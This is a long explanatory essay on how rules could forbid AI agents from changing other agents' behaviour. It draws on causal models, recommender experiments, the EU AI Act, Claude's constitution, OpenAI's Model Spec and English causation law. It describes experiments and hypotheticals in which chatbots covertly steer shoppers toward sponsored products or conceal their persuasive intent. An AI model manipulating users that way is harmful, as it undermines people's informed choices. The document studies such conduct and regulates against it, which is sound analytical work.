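# Rules that forbid an AI agent to cause changes in other agents' behaviour

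## What separates causing another agent's action from correlating with it?

Some rules forbid AI systems to change how others behave. A company might forbid its chatbot to push customers into purchases, or its purchasing program to persuade a supplier's program to abandon a price. The acting agent is the AI system that the rule binds, and the other agent is the person or AI system whose behaviour may change. The acting agent's behaviour depends on its policy, a mapping from situations to actions such as recommending, refusing or staying silent. In a modern AI system, most of this mapping comes from training instead of hand-written code, and the result is called a learned policy.

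The simplest form of the rule forbids an AI agent to cause another agent to act differently. Applying it requires telling causation from correlation, because an AI system's outputs can correlate with people's actions for several reasons, only one of which is that the outputs cause the actions. In their introduction to a series of essays on causality and AI safety, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues observe that influence is a causal concept, and that harm, manipulation and deception also build on causality. Researchers have since formalised some of these ideas. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists formal definitions of honest, deceptive and manipulative AI systems, along with a design for a recommender that would not polarise its users' politics.

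### A small causal model

Most of that work uses structural causal models, which are sets of variables with an equation for each that shows how its value depends on the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill, where the height of the flame equals the gas level multiplied by 1 if someone has pressed the igniter and by 0 if not. An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. If someone pours kerosene on the grill and lights it with a match, there is a flame wherever the gas knob is set. The equation for the flame no longer applies, but the equation for how flame cooks meat still does. An intervention that sets X to x is written do(X = x).

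Suppose a shopping assistant is the acting agent and a user is the other agent. The shop holds a sale half the time. The sale affects what the assistant recommends, and both the sale and the recommendation affect whether the user buys.

```
            Sale
           /    \
          v      v
Recommendation -> Purchase
```

During a sale the assistant recommends the product with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.1. During a sale the user buys with probability 0.8 after a recommendation and 0.7 without one. Outside a sale the figures are 0.2 and 0.1. Over 2,000 visits the shop's log would look, on average, like this:

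| | Visits with a recommendation | Purchases | Visits without one | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale on | 900 | 720 | 100 | 70 |
| No sale | 100 | 20 | 900 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 740 | 1,000 | 160 |

Users bought on 74% of visits with a recommendation and 16% of visits without one, a gap of 58 percentage points. Anyone who read only the bottom row would conclude that the assistant has a very large influence on its users.

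We can find the recommendation's effect by intervening on it. Under do(Recommendation = yes), the assistant recommends the product on every visit, whether or not there is a sale, which removes the arrow from Sale to Recommendation. Half the visits still fall during a sale, so the purchase rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%. Under do(Recommendation = no), it is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 40%, so the recommendation raises the purchase rate by 10 percentage points.

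The other 48 points come from the sale. Nine in ten of the 1,000 visits with a recommendation fell during a sale, and users would have bought on 64% of those 1,000 visits without the recommendation (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1). On the 1,000 visits that had no recommendation, they bought 16% of the time, which is 48 points lower.

### From the average to the single purchase

People enforcing such a rule usually face a complaint about a single case rather than an average, for example that a particular user bought something on a particular visit because of the assistant. Judging the complaint requires a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in that case if one thing had been different. Lawyers pose this question as the but-for test, in which they ask whether the outcome would have failed to occur without the act.

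Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality*, give a three-step method, which is to update beliefs about the background circumstances using what actually happened, change the one variable by intervention, and work out what follows with the background held fixed. In the shop, suppose that each user arrives with a hidden reluctance, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and buys if it is below the purchase probability for the situation. If a user saw a recommendation during a sale and bought, her number must be below 0.8. Without the recommendation, she would have bought only if it was below 0.7, which is true of seven-eighths of the possible values, so there is a one-in-eight chance that she would not have bought. For a user who saw a recommendation and bought outside a sale, the same steps give a chance of one in two, though the average effect is 10 percentage points in both situations.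 Of the 740 purchases that followed a recommendation, 100 would not have happened without it.

Even that figure depends on the assumption that a recommendation never puts anybody off. Suppose that during a sale 30% of users buy only if the assistant recommends the product, 20% buy only if it does not (because they distrust the pitch), and 50% buy either way. Outside a sale, suppose 20% buy only with a recommendation and 10% only without one. Every probability in the example stays the same, so no experiment on purchase rates could distinguish this shop from the original one, but 290 of the 740 purchases now depend on the recommendation. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) distinguishes the average effect from the effect in one case. Its example is a doctor who gives a patient a drug with an average effect of 0.5. The decision was right given the information available, whatever the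 drug did to that patient. For a rule about AI systems, this means that a well-run trial can establish that an assistant influences its users but leave the number influenced uncertain by a factor of nearly three.

### Where the misleading part of a correlation comes from

The sale is a common cause of the recommendation and the purchase. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, illustrate the same problem with a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon, sees a recommended winter hat and clicks on it. Someone buying gloves in winter may well have searched for a hat anyway. To separate the two possibilities, they looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped while direct traffic to the product recommended beside them stayed flat, so that a general rise in demand for both could not explain the extra clicks on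 the recommendation. They found over 4,000 such products in the browsing records of 2.1 million users, and estimated that at least 75% of the recommendation clicks would likely have happened without recommendations. The estimate is for one shop and uses data from 2013 and 2014.

If the common cause is recorded, an analyst can correct for it. Reading the shop's table one row at a time does this, and the gap within each row is 10 points. Often the cause is not recorded. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) tracked what people did on the web after an AI assistant named a brand, and still found an effect among users with no observed earlier interest in that product category. But something else could have drawn those users to the brand during the same session, and the paper acknowledges that only a randomised or similar design could rule this out.

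Prediction is a second source of correlation without causation, and AI systems are especially prone to it because training so often rewards prediction. A music recommender trained to maximise the chance that a user plays a song will recommend it to devoted fans, who check the artist's new releases every week and would have played the song regardless. In the extreme case, an assistant recommends a product to exactly those people who would buy it anyway, so its recommendations correlate perfectly with purchases but cause none of them. Formally this is another common cause, since the user's tastes drive both the recommendation and the purchase. But here the acting agent's own skill at prediction creates the correlation, so a rule that punished correlation would punish the best predictors most.

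Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, tried to stop Spotify from recommending items that people would have played anyway. Spotify already withholds recommendations at random in a small fraction of cases, which shows what people play unprompted. The team trained a model on data from cases with and without recommendations, and recommended an item only when the user was likely to play it if shown and unlikely to find it alone. In a live test on millions of users, this cut recommendations by 7%, with no statistically significant fall in the time people spent on recommended content. The team infers that about 93% of the original recommendations made a difference. The test supports less than that, because the team had tuned the system to reach a target reduction and the test did not remove the other 93%. Still, the result contrasts with Amazon's.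 Someone who wants a hat can search for one, whereas a listener who has never heard of a band has few other ways to come across it. Because of such differences, no standard discount can be applied to a correlation to estimate the effect.

The third source is the selection of cases. Suppose that recommendations have no effect on purchases, that the assistant makes one on half of all visits, and that users buy on half of the visits with a recommendation and half of those without. An auditor discards the visits with neither a recommendation nor a purchase because "nothing happened". Among the remaining visits, all of those without a recommendation end in a purchase, compared with half of those with one. The assistant now seems to halve sales, but only because of which visits the auditor discarded.

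A more common form of selection happens before any audit, when people choose for themselves whether to use an assistant. Amazon reports that customers who use its shopping assistant are over 60% more likely to buy on that trip. *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026) reports Adobe figures in which visitors who came to US shops from AI tools in September 2026 were 90% more likely to buy than other visitors. Neither number measures how much the AI caused people to buy, because people who ask detailed questions about a blender are often already about to buy one. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (Yan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much people who use an assistant can differ from those who don't. Among 31 million users of the Chinese travel site Ctrip, the 6% who had tried its AI assistant spent 797 minutes logged in, against 355 for the rest, and made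 more than twice as many searches. Part of that gap may exist because heavy users see the assistant's icon more often.

Random assignment deals with all of these problems at once, because a coin flip is unrelated to sales, tastes or intentions. It is the closest practical approximation to do(X = x). *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomised experiments at an online retailer in which adding generative AI to a step of the business raised sales by between 0% and 16.3%, depending on the step. Amazon's 60% comes from a different firm and uses a different measure, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the experimental figure is the one that measures a causal effect.

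Randomisation does not always shrink the estimated effect, either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With ordinary search that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people picked one. With a chatbot that listed those books first and described them neutrally, 26.8% did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the same chatbot was instructed to persuade, 61.2% did. Because the sponsored books and the version each person used were both chosen at random, the 34-point difference between the two chatbots is an effect of the instruction. A chatbot can therefore have a large causal influence on what people choose, and a rule could address that influence.

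### Why an AI system could not obey a total ban

It might seem that a cautious developer could now simply forbid all causal influence on other agents. No assistant in use could comply.

The difficulty comes from the but-for test. The majority in *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 US Supreme Court ruling on employment discrimination, describes the test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. It warns that this can be "a sweeping standard", since events often have many but-for causes. For example, if a crash would not have happened unless one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn, both failures are but-for causes of the crash.

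The but-for test counts even more things as causes when it is applied to an agent choosing among actions. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) describes a robot arm that is within reach of an object but moves away without touching it. By the but-for test, this movement is a cause of where the object ends up, because a different movement would have knocked it elsewhere. Once the arm is close enough to affect the object, every action available to it counts as a cause, including keeping clear. The test can separate situations in which the arm has influence from those in which it has none, but when the arm has influence, the test cannot identify the actions that leave the object alone. The paper adds that a "no influence" action may not exist for every agent.

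Their example is a machine and a block, but the reasoning also applies to conversation. Half of users buy the product if the shopping assistant recommends it, and 40% buy it if the assistant says nothing. Recommending causes some purchases and silence prevents them, and the assistant must do one or the other. Refusing to answer also affects the user, who then asks someone else or gives up. Warnings change behaviour too. EMARKETER's *AI is quietly deciding which products consumers never see* cites a February 2026 survey of 1,035 US adults in which 50.9% of those who shop with AI said they had abandoned a purchase after an assistant raised concerns. They may be wrong about what moved them, but if even a fraction are right, an assistant that notices a fault in a product will influence the buyer whether it mentions the fault or keeps quiet. An assistant that recommended at random would break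 the link with the sale, but the 10-point effect would remain.

A robot arm can stay on the far side of the room from people, but an assistant whose purpose is to answer people cannot avoid them. It would satisfy a total ban on changing their behaviour only if they did the same thing whatever it said. Treating silence as no influence may be sensible, but it abandons the total ban, because it takes one course of conduct as neutral and measures all others against it.

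### What a workable rule has to settle

A rule that an AI system could obey has to make three choices that the word "cause" leaves open.

The drafter has to decide which effects count. They may care about purchases or votes but not about which of two equally good recipes somebody cooks, and they may care about a shift in the average or about a particular person's decision. They have to define the acts just as carefully. A reply in the discussion under *Causality* points out that an intervention has a definite effect only if there is a definite way of setting the variable. "The assistant recommends the product" is too vague, because a neutral listing and a sales pitch for the same books differed by 34 points.

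Measuring an agent's influence also requires a baseline, meaning the alternative conduct to compare its action with. The shopping assistant's recommendation adds 10 points compared with staying silent. If the baseline is instead a practice of always recommending, the recommendation adds nothing and silence subtracts 10 points. Experiments can't determine which baseline is right, because that depends on what the assistant ought to have been doing, which people dispute.

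The last question is what means the acting agent may use to produce an effect, and from what motives. The size of the effect is a poor guide to whether the means were acceptable. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its persuasive intent, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. People also became worse at spotting the promotion. Of the books that a participant named as promoted, the average share that really were sponsored fell from 17.9% to 9.5%, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias. A limit on the amount of influence would therefore treat the concealed version as the milder offence, while most people who object to manipulation would call it the worse one. The effect can also be the same when the motives differ. An assistant may recommend a blender because its training rewarded accurate answers or because it rewarded sales, but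 if the words are the same, so is their effect on the user.

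## Which rules already forbid AI systems to change what people do?

Lawmakers and AI companies have already written rules about AI systems that change people's behaviour. The main ones ban influence that uses certain means, has certain motives or causes certain harms. They don't restrict other influence, however much it changes behaviour. The most detailed rule is in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law on the sale and use of AI systems. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI have also published documents on how their models should treat people.

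### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It concerns AI systems that distort people's behaviour, "causing them to take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

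1. Somebody places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide as they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

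A "plausible causal link" must also connect the technique to the changed behaviour, and that behaviour to the harm. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The words about a decision "not otherwise taken" in Article 5 are a but-for test, but this test is much narrower than the one no assistant could pass, because it covers only the effect of the forbidden technique. In the shop from the previous section, a recommendation raised purchases by 10 percentage points compared with silence. Article 5 doesn't call for that comparison. If the assistant recommends a blender honestly, it uses no forbidden technique, so the 10 points don't matter. If it uses a trick, the natural baseline is the same assistant without the trick. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 40.7% of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot hid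 its persuasive intent, compared with 26.8% with the neutral chatbot. A regulator who treated the hidden persuasion as the technique would estimate its effect at about 14 percentage points.

The European Commission distinguishes manipulation from persuasion with a different comparison, saying that manipulation usually leads people to decisions they might not have made if they had been fully aware of the influences on them. Asking what someone would have done if they had known about a technique can give a different answer from asking what they would have done without it. Suppose the assistant falsely tells a customer that only one blender is left. She had already decided to buy it, but would have walked out if she had known about the lie. Disclosing the lie would have prevented the purchase, even though the lie didn't cause it. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist,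 and these can cause a purchase that disclosure would not have prevented.

### Whose purpose counts

The Act does not define subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, so the European Commission supplies working definitions. Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, for example by flashing an image too briefly for anyone to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed to, or objectively aim to, influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting biases or weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people.

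The guidelines apply the ban to systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, including systems that learned to do so in training, even though the word "purposefully" suggests that a person must have had the purpose. The objective of distorting behaviour can even belong to the system itself, because the Act recognises that AI systems may pursue implicit objectives.

However, the company's conduct still matters. If manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental", the system does not count as deploying purposefully manipulative techniques, provided that the company took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. Whether the company could have foreseen the harm also affects whether it counts as reasonably likely. The ban therefore resembles negligence law, which holds people responsible for failing to take reasonable care. A shop that never tested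 its assistant for high-pressure selling would be in a weaker position than one that tested it and fixed the problems it found, even if neither intended any pressure.

### Why a likely effect is enough

As the example shop showed, it is hard to prove that a particular customer would have decided differently. EU consumer law has a method that avoids this problem, and the European Commission borrows it.

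The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a 2005 EU law, prohibits unfair, misleading and aggressive business practices that can cause consumers to make transactional decisions they would not otherwise have made. An authority must show that a practice is likely to affect the decision of an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. It doesn't have to prove that the practice changed anyone's behaviour or swayed a minimum percentage of customers. Authorities and courts judge for themselves how a typical person would react, and the Commission advises them to draw on behavioural research. The Court of Justice has held that the presentation of accurate information can mislead, so even accurate information can break the rules.

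The guidelines on Article 5 require only sufficient indication that a system is likely to distort behaviour or is capable of doing so. Randomised trials can provide such evidence.

A court could still refuse to apply "reasonably likely" to the changed decision, because Article 5 uses the phrase to describe the harm. It could then require proof that someone's decision actually changed, at least in a case based on the system's effect rather than its objective.

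Personalisation also makes the guidelines harder to apply. They start from the average individual in the group that the system affects, but an assistant that adapts its pitch to each customer may have no typical pitch to assess. In such cases the European Commission allows authorities to examine the effect on specific people. Authorities would then again face the problem of working out what a person would have done without the system, although they could still rely on what the technique was capable of doing to that person.

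### What Article 5 leaves alone

The requirement of significant harm excludes from the ban many cases that most people would call manipulation. Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and its significance depends on severity, duration, reversibility, the number of people affected and how vulnerable they are. But the effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case. A million customers who each overpay slightly for a blender would probably not meet that standard, however large the total. The European Commission says the ban does not cover a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because temporary discomfort is not significant harm.

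Lawful persuasion also falls outside the ban. The guidelines describe it as open about its aims, accurate in its information and respectful of people's ability to judge for themselves. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, and neither are personalised recommendations based on transparent algorithms and the user's preferences. A system does manipulate a shopper if it secretly reads her emotions to offer her higher prices when she is most likely to buy.

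Under these rules, a shopping assistant that recommends a blender and gives accurate reasons is at most persuading the customer. If it secretly promotes sponsored blenders, it may be using a deceptive technique, but a disappointing blender is unlikely to count as significant harm. The consumer directive doesn't require significant harm, so it is the more likely basis for a complaint. If the assistant concealed sponsorship in the same way to sell customers loans they could not repay, the financial harm could bring it within Article 5(1)(a). The ban in Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, such as one that sells insurance to older people by taking advantage of reduced cognitive capacity.

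Both bans protect only people. For example, if a purchasing program tricks a supplier's program into lowering its price but does not distort any person's behaviour, Article 5(1)(a) does not apply, even if the supplier loses a great deal of money.

### Claude's constitution

The AI Act imposes duties on the companies that provide or use an AI system. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is addressed mainly to the model itself and describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic uses the text in training, so it is meant to shape the learned policy directly. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document, and that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

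Claude's constitution bans manipulation and lists legitimate means of influence. It also gives direct harms more weight than harms that occur "via the free actions of a third party", a distinction that resembles an old legal doctrine about voluntary acts. Another factor is whether Claude would be the proximate cause, which in law means a cause close enough to the harm to carry responsibility for it.

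Suppose an assistant helps a user write a message urging her brother to put his savings into a bad investment. She decides to send it, and he decides to invest. Under this ranking, his loss has less weight than it would if the assistant had moved the money itself. This is a problem for a rule against changing behaviour, because the effects it covers all pass through other people's choices. If every such choice counted as free, the ranking would give less weight to nearly everything the rule was meant to cover. The ban on manipulation limits the problem, because a manipulated choice is hardly free.

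Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. They grant that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and make it harder for people to manipulate the model into bad behaviour. But they argue that rules can't anticipate every situation, and that a narrow rule may teach a model something broader than its author intended. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even when this doesn't serve the user, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping. By the same reasoning, an assistant trained never to affect what people buy might become evasive about everything else too. Anthropic presents this account of training as its present understanding, and it gives reason for caution about narrow rules but doesn't prove that they must fail.

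Anthropic also rejects the idea that saying less is always safe, writing in its guidelines for Claude that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". In several situations, it wants Claude to say things that could change a decision. For example, if a user asks Claude to fix a software bug in a way that seems wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should then respect the user's wishes. Claude should also consider users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic.

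A shopping assistant built on Claude could therefore tell a customer that the cheaper blender would meet her needs and leave the decision to her. The shop may make reasonable product decisions without explaining them, which presumably includes limiting the assistant to its own range. But if the shop told the assistant to trick customers, being ethical should generally take priority over being helpful to the shop, though Askell and colleagues want Claude to weigh these priorities together rather than apply them mechanically.

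### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) description of its models' intended behaviour, puts more emphasis on whose goals an assistant serves. In the October 2025 version, the rule "Don't have an agenda" forbids the assistant from ever trying to steer users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own". Steering can include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, selective emphasis and refusing to discuss controversial topics, so an assistant can break the rule by staying silent.

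OpenAI has since revised the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update in December 2025 that added principles for users under 18, and another in August 2026 that dealt with teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's capabilities, among other things. Neither summary mentions a change to the rules on manipulation, though both updates included smaller edits.

The words "of its own" allow a lot of persuasion on somebody else's behalf. If a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the assistant to change his mind, the assistant should argue the other side, and declining counts as a violation. Developers, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, may tell the assistant to take one side of a political argument. In one of the document's examples, a shop called Acme instructs its assistant not to mention other shops and to steer conversations towards Acme's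 products, and OpenAI expects the assistant to comply.

But the assistant may not pursue revenue for OpenAI itself, and no developer or user can override that rule. In another example, a user with little money asks about upgrading from the free version of ChatGPT. The assistant should compare the two plans and point out that the free one may be enough. Telling the user to "definitely upgrade" breaks the rule. An equally enthusiastic pitch for an Acme blender could be acceptable if Acme had asked for it. The two pitches might affect the customer in the same way, but they would serve different companies.

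Some limits apply no matter who benefits. The assistant must not help anyone manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. It may write a speech for a candidate, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities. OpenAI also commits not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Under another rule, the assistant should support people's independence in major personal decisions, so it should not answer "yes" when someone asks whether to break up with a partner. This rule is the closest in the document to a ban on influence, because even a sincere, well-reasoned "yes" would break it.

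The document also distinguishes advice from independent action. A user who has fallen out with a colleague can get suggestions about what to say, but the assistant must never contact the colleague on its own initiative. Either might change the colleague's behaviour, but with advice the user decides whether to act.

It is less clear whether the Model Spec forbids hidden sponsorship, and none of its examples settles the question. Suppose Acme tells its assistant to favour sponsored blenders and conceal this. The rule against the assistant pursuing its own agenda doesn't clearly apply, because the agenda is Acme's. A separate rule forbids lying and deliberately withholding important information, but developers can override it with an explicit instruction. The commitment on large-scale manipulation might still cover the case. OpenAI also warns that some forms of intentional deception violate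 its separate usage policies, which bind the developer.

### How the rules differ

| | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal test | The person would otherwise have decided differently; a plausible link runs from technique to behaviour to harm | No single test; direct harms weigh more than harms through a third party's free actions | None for steering; the rule concerns what the assistant tries to do |
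| Forbidden means | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Manipulation, as opposed to listed legitimate means | Manipulation, concealment and selective emphasis that serve the assistant's own agenda; targeted political manipulation for anyone |
| Mental element | An objective or an effect; no human intent needed | No separate test of intent; the aim is to instil good values and judgment | For steering, an agenda of the assistant's own |
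| Harm threshold | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | No single threshold; Claude is to weigh harms, apart from a few absolute limits | None for steering |
| Who is bound | Companies and others that provide or use the system | The model, through training | The model, through training; separate usage policies bind developers |

Article 5, Claude's constitution and the Model Spec all allow an assistant to change somebody's mind with accurate and relevant information. They differ on the concealed pitch for a sponsored blender. Article 5 probably doesn't forbid it, because the harm is too small. Claude's constitution gives the clearest reason to refuse, since it treats manipulating a customer as wrong even if she loses little. Under the Model Spec, whether the pitch is allowed depends on how far a developer's instruction can override the default of honesty.

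Article 5 and the Model Spec's rule on steering also require different evidence. An investigator can apply Article 5 by studying the technique, its likely effects and the company's precautions, without establishing what anyone intended. To apply the Model Spec's rule, an investigator must judge whose goal the assistant was pursuing, which the assistant's words alone may not reveal.

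## When does a person's voluntary act break the causal chain in law?

Claude's constitution gives less weight to harms that happen through somebody else's free choice. Criminal law in England and most other common-law countries goes further. If Ann persuades Ben to do something, and Ben acts freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the facts, courts generally hold that only Ben caused the result. Lawyers call Ben's act a *novus actus interveniens*, or an intervening voluntary act.

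The classic account of the doctrine is *Causation in the Law* (1959, second edition 1985) by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. If an ordinary breeze carries the flames to a nearby wood, the man has burned it down. But if the flames are about to die out and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger has burned it down. In both versions the wood would have survived without the cigarette, so the but-for test gives the same result.

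Hart and Honoré start from simple actions, such as breaking or bending something by hand. They describe "he caused it" as a long-range version of "he did it", in a passage that Steward quotes in *Causing Things and Doing Things* (2014). The description fits when the effect needs only normal conditions, such as a breeze. When the effect also needs another person's intervention, it is not merely an extension of what the first person did.

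They state that the criminal rule holds only "normally", and they add two further conditions. The second person must intend to exploit the situation that the first created, and the two must not be acting together, so partners in a burglary can't escape blame by pointing to each other.

In the example shop, 100 of the 740 purchases that followed a recommendation would not have happened without it. If the customers knew what they were buying and nobody pressured them, Hart and Honoré's test implies that the assistant caused none of these purchases. Under this test, an assistant could obey a ban on causing other people's behaviour while influencing almost everybody it talked to, whereas the but-for test makes such a ban impossible to obey.

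### Kennedy and the prepared syringe

The leading English case is *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, which the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, decided in 2007. Marco Bosque asked Simon Kennedy for something to help him sleep. Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin and handed him the syringe. Bosque injected himself and died, and a jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter.

The Lords quashed the conviction. *Causing trouble* (2007), a commentary on the case, sets out the main steps in their reasoning. Supplying the heroin was a crime, but it did not by itself harm Bosque. The prosecution had to prove that Kennedy had administered the drug or caused Bosque to take it. Bosque had a choice, knew what he was doing and injected himself, so Kennedy had done neither. The Lords also overruled the conviction of a man who had held a belt tight around a friend's arm while the friend injected himself, because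 even physical help did not make the injection the helper's act.

Their judgment quotes the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who wrote that urging someone to act may make the act much more likely but does not cause it "in the sense in which one causes a kettle of water to boil". On this view, even if a randomised trial showed that an assistant's advice doubled the number of people who did something, the advice would not have caused any of them to do it. Under the structural causal models used in AI safety research, the same result would be clear evidence of causation.

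The House of Lords held that a drug supplier is never guilty of manslaughter if "a fully informed and responsible adult" freely takes the drug and dies.

### What makes an act less than voluntary

That answer depends on the person being "fully informed and responsible". The Lords recognised exceptions for the young, the vulnerable and people not fully responsible for their actions, and for duress, necessity, deception and mistake.

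Duress and necessity make an act less than free, and self-defence and legal duty can too, as *R v Pagett* (1983) shows. David Pagett held his pregnant 16-year-old girlfriend in front of him as a shield and fired a shotgun at police officers. The officers, left with little real choice, fired back and killed her. The Court of Appeal upheld his manslaughter conviction, reasoning that a reasonable act of self-preservation, or an act done to perform a legal duty, does not break the causal chain.

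Similarly, if a woman injures herself fleeing an attacker, he has caused the injury unless her reaction was so extraordinary that nobody could have expected it.

To break the causal chain, an act must also be deliberate. *Causation in (Criminal) Law* (Simester, 2017) cites a 1910 Kentucky case in which a company spilled petrol through a town and a man's cigar set it alight. The company would not have been liable for the fire if he had started it on purpose, but his act did not relieve the company of responsibility if he was merely careless.

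Incapacity is harder to assess, because people can understand what they are doing and still have little control over it. Bernard Rebelo sold a toxic chemical as a slimming aid to Eloise Parry, who died after taking it. In his first appeal, the judges stressed that capacity and autonomy are different (extract in Mental Capacity Law and Policy, *Distinguishing capacity and autonomy*). The trial judge had been wrong to tell the jury that lacking mental capacity, as defined in a 2005 statute, was enough to show a lack of autonomy. After a retrial, the Court of Appeal (2021) approved a fuller direction, under which Rebelo had "only set the scene" if Parry's decision was, or might have been, fully free, voluntary and informed. The burden was therefore on the prosecution to rule out a free choice.

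In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), the first person's wrong had damaged the second person's capacity. A machine at a car factory severely injured Thomas Corr, who developed depression and took his own life nearly six years after the accident. His employer accepted responsibility for the accident and the depression but not for the death. The House of Lords held the employer responsible for the death too. An illness that the employer had caused impaired Corr's judgment, so he was not an adult of sound mind making a decision about his future. The case concerned compensation rather than a crime, but the Lords still asked whether his act was voluntary and informed.

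### Does a hidden purpose make a choice uninformed?

Deception can prevent a choice from being informed, but courts have had trouble deciding which deceptions do so. English judges spent five years on the question in the case of Benjamin Field. Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher of 69, believed that Field was his loving partner. He died in 2015, probably from a combination of whisky and a prescribed sedative. The prosecution alleged that Field had given him one or both, or smothered him, to inherit under his will.

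The trial judge told the jury that Farquhar's agreement to drink would not prevent them from finding that Field caused his death, unless Farquhar knew the whisky was meant to kill him. Appeal judges approved this direction in 2021. They compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a companion has falsely promised to rescue him. Farquhar thought he was drinking with someone who would look after him, so he did not understand how much danger he was in.

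A new panel of the Court of Appeal (2026) disagreed, holding that Farquhar was drinking whisky knowingly and voluntarily, and that Field's secret intention did not change this. Legally, Field was in much the same position as Kennedy with the syringe. The full judgment, *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026), notes that Farquhar liked malt whisky but was not an alcoholic, so addiction had not made him less able to choose.

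Prosecutors appealed to the UK Supreme Court. The issues included whether the court should reconsider *Kennedy*, according to the case summary for *R v Field* (2026). In December 2026 the judges unanimously declined to depart from *Kennedy*. Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case* reports that they held that a decision to drink or take a drug is not uninformed merely because the supplier secretly intends it to be fatal. Field faces a retrial, where the prosecution could still try to prove that he gave Farquhar the sedative without his knowledge.

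The word "merely" allows an exception for the weak swimmer, because a false promise of rescue makes the swim more dangerous than the swimmer believes. The 2021 judges thought that Field's pretence had also hidden a danger. Their argument has some force, because a real partner would have called for help. Hiding a purpose is therefore hard to distinguish from hiding a danger.

*Field* would excuse a good deal of covert persuasion by the shopping assistant. A customer who buys a sponsored blender knows its price and what it does, even if the assistant hides why it recommended the blender. Her decision would probably count as informed unless the assistant lied about the blender itself. The European Commission's comparison with a fully aware customer supports the opposite conclusion. *Field* is a rule about homicide and was not designed for advertising, but a drafter who borrowed the phrase "free,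 deliberate and informed" would need to say whether an informed customer must know the adviser's motives.

### When the law looks at foreseeability instead

A stranger's deliberate act has not always broken the causal chain in English law, even in criminal cases. The Empress Car Company kept a diesel tank in a yard that drained into a river. It had bypassed the barrier built to contain spills, and the outlet tap had no lock. InforMEA, a database of environmental law, records that an unknown person opened the tap in March 1995 and the tank emptied. In 1998 the House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing pollution.

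In *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority*, Lord Hoffmann distinguished ordinary events from extraordinary ones. Vandalism is an ordinary fact of life, so a company that leaves a tap unlocked can cause the pollution that a vandal releases. A terrorist attack might be extraordinary enough to relieve the company of responsibility. He also denied that causation has one meaning throughout the law, and said that whether someone caused something depends on "the rule by which the responsibility is being attributed".

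In *Kennedy*, the Lords didn't doubt the result in *Empress Car*, but they refused to apply its reasoning to a person who takes a drug that someone else supplied. They pointed out that the question in *Empress Car* was what had caused the pollution, not what had caused the stranger to open the tap. Applying a rule about changing other agents' behaviour requires asking what caused the other agent to act, so *Empress Car* supports such a rule less than it might seem to.

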